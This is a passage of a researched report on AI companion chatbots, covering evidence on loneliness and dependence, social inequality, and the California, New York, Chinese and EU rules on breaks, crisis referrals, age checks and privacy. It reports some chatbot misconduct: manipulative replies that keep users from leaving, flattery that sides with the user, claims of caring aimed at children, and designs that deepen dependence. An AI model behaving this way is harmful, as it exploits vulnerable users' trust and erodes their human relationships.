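*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* raises a more practical objection, arguing that kindness depends on exchanging empathy and that people will stop both asking for it and giving it. People might prefer chatbots because asking a friend for empathy is often an imposition, and friends tend to reply with unwanted advice. If Ruth stops ringing her sister, the sister loses a chance to help and perhaps a reason to ring Ruth with her own troubles. Landes and Everett take a middle position in *AI Should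 Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, and Inzlicht and colleagues likewise suggest that people could use AI to get better at expressing empathy.

Institutions might withdraw too. Inzlicht and colleagues list the loss of caring jobs among the risks. A health service might offer a chatbot to people on its waiting list because it is better than nothing, then decide that it needs fewer therapists, leaving people with only the chatbot. Studies of individual users can't test this prediction, because it is about how institutions set their budgets. Weinberg's defence of fixes, that they give people time to work on the underlying problem, holds only if somebody does that work.

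### Could reliance feed itself?

The fear is that chatbot use and isolation reinforce each other. An isolated person feels better after talking to a chatbot, so they return to it and see less of other people. With less practice, they find people harder to deal with, so they rely on the chatbot more. The evidence for these steps varies a great deal.

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
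| Isolated people turn to AI | Folk and Dunn's four surveys over a year | Fairly good, but no experiment |
| Confiding in AI makes people prefer it | The four-week ChatGPT trial | Experimental, but only for stated preferences |
| Using AI reduces contact with people | Zhao and colleagues' two-week block | Experimental, but mostly for practical use |
| Less contact weakens social skills | No direct measurement | Conjecture |
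| People come to seem harder work | Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments | Experimental, but small effects |
| Harder encounters lead to more reliance | No direct test | Conjecture |

Several researchers expect social skills to decline. Shi and colleagues argue that people who turn to AI for support will have fewer chances to practise, and Inzlicht and colleagues compare the effect to drivers losing their sense of direction by overusing GPS. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people form with chatbots carry over to their interactions with other people. Aalto University says long-term use may damage users' ability to navigate real relationships, but the study behind this claim relied on social media data and users' own accounts. A direct test would have strangers rate participants' conversations before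 and after months of heavy AI use.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a hint that any loss isn't severe. If ChatGPT had left its users badly out of practice, their first conversations without it should have been awkward. Instead, the gap in daily social contact between people who gave up AI for two weeks and the comparison group widened as the days passed. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of those who gave it up described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. But these people had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and someone who has confided only in an AI companion for two years might find giving it up much harder.

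The same experiment offers some support for the idea that reliance builds up. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. But early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

Weak evidence also suggests that comfort from AI reduces the wish for company. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes an experiment in which 167 students read about a chatbot and imagined using it. Those who read about an emotionally skilled one reported better personal wellbeing but less motivation to socialise, and feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both results. In a second experiment, with 350 students, the effects were stronger when students imagined the chatbot sitting in their room. Because the students only imagined using the chatbots,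 their answers may mostly reflect what people believe about them.

The cycle could continue even if people keep their social skills. Ibrahim and colleagues think that flattering chatbots raise people's standards for feeling understood, which would make friends disappointing.

Even if chatbot use and isolation do increase each other, they need not keep growing. Suppose that Ruth starts talking to her chatbot for an extra hour a week, and that every extra hour eventually isolates her enough to add another six minutes. Those six minutes add 36 seconds, and so on, and the total increase levels off at about 67 minutes. If every extra hour added 50 minutes, the increase would level off at six hours, and if it added a full hour, the increase would never level off. Nobody has measured how much further use an extra hour leads to. The average effects in the studies are small, which suggests that most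 people are closer to the first case, but averages can hide a few people for whom the effect is much stronger.

### Do the connected gain more than the isolated?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, argues that those few will mostly be people who were already isolated. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, of three institutions in Singapore, distinguish people who use AI alongside their human relationships, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation, from people who use it in place of relationships they lack. The first group benefits, while the second may lose social skills and become more isolated. This account comes from a blog post, *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which quotes the paper's announcement and describes the paper as a framework built on existing studies, with no new trial.

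The internet offers a precedent. In 2002, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. They called this "rich get richer". Chatbots might widen the gap more than the internet did, because lonely people in 1990s chat rooms were at least talking to other people.

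However, "deepening inequality" could mean either that AI helps isolated people less than others or that it harms them. If a chatbot lowered loneliness by four points among people with close friends and by one point among people without, the gap would widen by three points, but both groups would be less lonely. If it made isolated people lonelier, they would need protection from it. Hu's study of Chinese students supports the first meaning, since those with little human support seemed to gain little from AI but did not seem to become lonelier. According to Stanford's summary of the Character.AI survey, users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, which fits the second. But they may have been struggling before they turned to AI, so the claim that AI harms isolated people still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

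Among older adults in the Guangzhou survey, using AI for company was associated with less loneliness, especially for those with few human ties. This conflicts with both versions of the inequality argument, which predicts the opposite, though the evidence comes from a single survey.

Companies also have a financial interest in who relies on AI. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in which companies market AI companions as a source of meaningful connection but design some of them to deepen dependence, often harming the user. If so, companies may profit most from users who have the fewest other people to talk to.

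### Supplement or substitute?

Most people who try AI for companionship don't seem to have replaced anyone with it. In an American and British survey, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

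Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used AI models to classify 5,126 Reddit posts from mental health communities. Only 1,280 of the posts compared AI with human therapy, so the paper's counts don't establish the conclusion in Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support* that most users see AI as a supplement to human therapy.

| How the writer compared AI with therapy | Posts | Share of comparisons |
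|---|---|---|
| Worse | 639 | 50% |
| Complementary | 478 | 37% |
| Better | 163 | 13% |

These figures are approximate, since the best model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on this question when the researchers checked it against human judgments. They also measure opinions of AI, not whether the writer has a therapist. Someone who can't afford therapy may think a chatbot is worse than a therapist but still use it as a substitute. The few writers who preferred AI had typically struggled to get professional care, which fits the inequality argument.

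The posts suggest which uses go well. A favourable opinion of AI was closely associated with its having helped with a task, such as reflecting or coping (0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but not with feeling a bond with it (0.12). The first figure is partly circular, because someone who says that AI helped them is already expressing a favourable opinion. But writers who used it for companionship or repeated reassurance were also more negative, and often described guilt, dependence or worsening symptoms.

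There is little evidence about disabled people beyond posts describing practical support. Such support made up 12.6% of the uses that writers described. Much of it was help with organisation for people with ADHD or autism, and these posts were more often positive. A person who uses AI to plan the day may not be giving up any human company. They may even have more energy for it, though the posts can't show that.

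The distinction between supplementing human company and substituting for it overlooks people who have little company to begin with. Suppose Margaret is 81, has outlived her friends and spends her evenings watching television. A chatbot would replace the television, so she would lose little practice with people. The danger for her is that her son hears she has a chatbot to talk to and stops driving over on Sundays.

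## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

California, New York and China now regulate chatbots that people use for companionship. Some places already require companies to respond to signs of suicide risk, and in 2027 two American states will restrict how chatbots behave with children. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these safeguards works. The American laws do little for adults, and some may not cover a general-purpose chatbot like Ruth's.

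### Telling users that they are talking to AI

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell adults that a companion chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. New York's stricter statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues.

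Most attached users already know they are talking to an AI, so these notices give them no new information. A notice might still change how they feel, since recipients in Yin's experiment felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. That could make a chatbot less absorbing, but it could also take comfort away from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

The people in the experiment were learning the truth for the first time, whereas a New Yorker may see the same notice every evening for a year and stop reading it. Interrupting an attached user could also hurt them. Replika distressed many users when it removed a feature in 2023, although that was a much bigger change than showing a notice. Until someone tests reminders on long-term users, a notice at the start of a conversation seems safer than one in the middle of a confession.

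Two new laws go further for children by restricting what a chatbot can claim about itself. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion when talking to children, or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars a chatbot from suggesting to a child that it is alive or has human emotions, or implying that the two have a personal relationship.

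Most adolescents in Kim's experiment preferred the friendly chatbot, which would probably break both laws because it claimed to care about the student. Some teenagers may therefore look for a product that doesn't comply, unless companies can make a chatbot that is warm without claiming to have feelings.

### Breaks and time limits

California's SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. Few people talk to a chatbot for that long. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Ruth used her chatbot on and off from nine until one, so a three-hour reminder might have come at midnight, but the law doesn't require one for adults.

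Adam's Law will set much tighter limits. By default, a child will get one hour per session and two hours per day across all of one company's companion chatbots. Companies will also have to turn off push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account will be able to change these settings. But Ruth's niece Ella could use up her two hours on one company's app and then open another's.

Nobody seems to have tested whether two hours is the right limit. The best evidence for cutting back is the trial in which two weeks without AI made adults slightly less lonely, but it tested a complete block rather than a daily limit.

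Adam's Law also bars chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks. There is better evidence of this problem, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept adults in the conversation. But the most effective reply only hinted that the chatbot had more to say, and a company could argue that such a hint doesn't discourage a break.

There is less evidence for the limits on memory. California will require chatbots to turn off memory of past conversations for children by default, with some exceptions. New York will prohibit a chatbot from using personal information that a child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Memory did little to build attachment among the adults in Kirk's trial.

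Limiting a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous. California lets a chatbot remember what it needs to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception. If Ella mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot apparently couldn't take them into account on Tuesday.

### Detecting a crisis

In a crisis protocol, software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user types, and the chatbot then refers the user to a service such as 988, the American crisis line. SB 243 requires such a protocol for users of any age. So does the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), part of the state's first law on AI companions.

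Adam's Law adds duties when a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger. The company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm, but the law allows the crisis-line connection instead. If a company learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

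Transluce's simulated conversations showed that a referral doesn't make the rest of a reply safe. It is also unclear how many people call the number they see.

Alerts to parents could save lives, but they may also lead some teenagers to hide what they are thinking, as one adult in the Elon survey did with a therapist. California tells companies not to notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, such as when the parent is violent. Companies have to judge that risk from the child's messages alone.

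### Encouraging contact with people

A chatbot could suggest that Ruth ring her sister, or help her plan what to say to Tom. The American laws don't require this, though they prohibit some ways of discouraging contact with other people. In California, a chatbot may not discourage a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult. In New York, it may not encourage a child to withdraw from people or keep the conversations secret.

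The best evidence for this safeguard comes from the experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go through with it. A specific task like this is probably more useful than a general suggestion to talk to a friend, especially for people who have nobody to call. Timing matters too, since suggesting that Ruth call her sister would be more useful at 6 p.m. than at midnight.

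### Checking ages

Rules for children require a company to know which users are children. Adam's Law lets the company get an age range from the user's operating system or app store, or treat every user as a child. An age range from the operating system is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device.

Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a large platform. Character.AI has about 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. If a check wrongly classed 5% of adults as minors and 10% of minors as adults, it would restrict about 945,000 adults and miss about 210,000 minors. A third of the people it classed as minors would be adults.

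The age check also reduces adults' privacy. New York will prohibit companies from offering the restricted features to any user whose age they haven't checked. Those features include flattery and the use of personal information from earlier sessions, so an adult who wants a chatbot to remember their divorce will have to show that they aren't a child. Companies must offer more than one way to do this, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

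### Who else can read the conversation?

Confiding in a chatbot can feel private, but the company may keep a record. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporation?* (2026) warns that humanlike design can make it hard to tell intimacy from corporate surveillance. AI companies often keep conversations to train new models, Newsday reports, and police have begun to request them. The conversations can also become evidence in civil cases. If Ruth and Tom divorced, a judge might see her account of the quarrel. American courts generally protect what a patient tells a therapist, but people who confide in a chatbot can't count on the same protection.

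Safety rules can make privacy problems worse. Adam's Law requires companies to keep conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in certain cases, including after an alert to a parent. During that time they can't delete the child's account. These records could help a family find out what happened, as in the Raine case, but they also preserve some of a teenager's most private messages. The law also prohibits companies from selling personal information they collect from children through the chatbot.

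Tom has even less control, because Ruth pasted in his message and described how he behaved without his agreement. The American companion laws protect only the person using the chatbot. European data protection law also covers information about Tom, but he can't easily use his rights if he doesn't know the company has it. Ruth could protect him a little by leaving out his name and anything else that identifies him.

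### The rules and their status

| Rule | Starts | Protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | All users | State attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Government regulators |
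| New York's law on unsafe features | January 2027 | Under-18s | State attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Under-18s | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation; harmed children can also sue |

New York's governor signed the second of the state's laws on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

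A gap between two Californian laws may leave companies with no duty to remind children to take breaks for the first six months of 2027, unless another law requires it. SB 1119 deletes the duties towards known minors in SB 243, including the break reminder, and the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. The bill sets no later date for the deletion, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

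China's measures do more for adults. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists six banned practices. One covers excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and undermining users' real-world relationships. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launch and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

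This ban covers most of the harms that researchers worry about, but it will be hard to apply. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dependence, so regulators will struggle to tell when a company has caused it. The measures also encourage companies to expand companionship services for elderly people, some of whom may come to depend on them.

The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Its AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and set August 2026 as the start date. The Act also prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Data protection law has had a more visible effect so far, as the basis for Italy's 2023 order against Replika.

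In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate and limit the risks of their chatbots. The companies are Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC is conducting a study, not a prosecution, and was still preparing its report in June 2026. That month, its chairman told MLex (2026) that the report could give lawmakers the evidence they lack.

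Several bills are before Congress. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators introduced in June over concerns about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. A bill from July would bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, and that the House has passed a rival package that several senators call "toothless". Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

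### Is Ruth's chatbot a companion?

Ruth confides in a general-purpose chatbot that she also uses for work. Whether a law covers that chatbot depends on whether lawmakers defined the chatbots to be regulated by what they are built for or by what they can do.

| Rule | What it covers | Ruth's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Doubtful |
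| California's SB 243 | Systems with human-like responses that are capable of meeting a user's social needs | Probably covered |
| New York's law on unsafe features | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language | Covered, unless an exemption applies |
| China's interim measures | Services that imitate a person to provide continuing emotional interaction | Unclear |

SB 243 excludes a chatbot that is "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity. Ruth's chatbot helped her with an apology and kept her company until one, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply. But Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), from the same legislature, describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for things like emotional support and friendship, and Ruth's chatbot would not fit that description. The statute's wording matters more than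 a committee's summary, but a company could use the summary to argue that lawmakers never meant to include its product.

New York's newer law largely closes this gap for children. Its exemption for research and efficiency tools applies only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State objects that the definition is too broad and would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The objection has some merit, since a homework helper that remembers a pupil's exam nerves from last week could break the law. But a narrow definition would miss many of the people who confide in chatbots, because most of them use general-purpose products. Companies also have an interest in narrow definitions, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI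 chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to write the rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

Even if SB 243 covers Ruth's chatbot, only its crisis protocol would apply to her. The company doesn't have to notify her that the chatbot isn't human, because she already knows, and she is too old for the break reminder. New York's first law would add a notice every three hours, if it covered her chatbot at all. Neither law addresses flattering answers about who was right, which are what is most likely to affect her relationship with Tom.

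### What companies could publish

SB 243 will soon produce some public data. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that the software identifies most people in danger, or that it often flags harmless messages, such as quoted song lyrics.

Suppose clinicians read a random sample of 10,000 conversations and find suicidal intent in 50 of them. The software had flagged 40 of the 50 for referral, along with 200 others. It caught 80% of the real cases, but only 17% of its referrals went to people with suicidal intent. If the company published only the total number of referrals, 240, readers could not work out either percentage.

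Other safeguards also need better measures than a count of how often they appear:

| Safeguard | Easy to count | Better evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices | Notices shown | Distress and dependence among long-term users who receive more or fewer notices at random |
| Break reminders | Reminders shown | How many users stop for the night, compared with similar users who saw no reminder |
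| Crisis referrals | Referrals made | Share of real cases caught, share of false alarms and how many people contact the service |
| Encouraging human contact | Suggestions made | How many users contact someone within a week, compared with users who got no suggestion |
| Age checks | Accounts checked | Adults wrongly restricted, children missed and how long the company keeps the evidence |

Companies can run most of these comparisons easily, because they already test different versions of their products on users. They may already have some of the results. The FTC demanded that companies describe, by age group, any safeguards they had tested or introduced, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. The main difficulty is that a company can't see whether someone who closed its app went to bed, rang a friend or opened a rival's product, so it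 would have to ask them.

Adam's Law requires outside audits of companies' child safety measures, including how the companies tested whether those measures work. The first audits of existing products are due by January 2029, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so most makers of dedicated companion apps are probably exempt until then.
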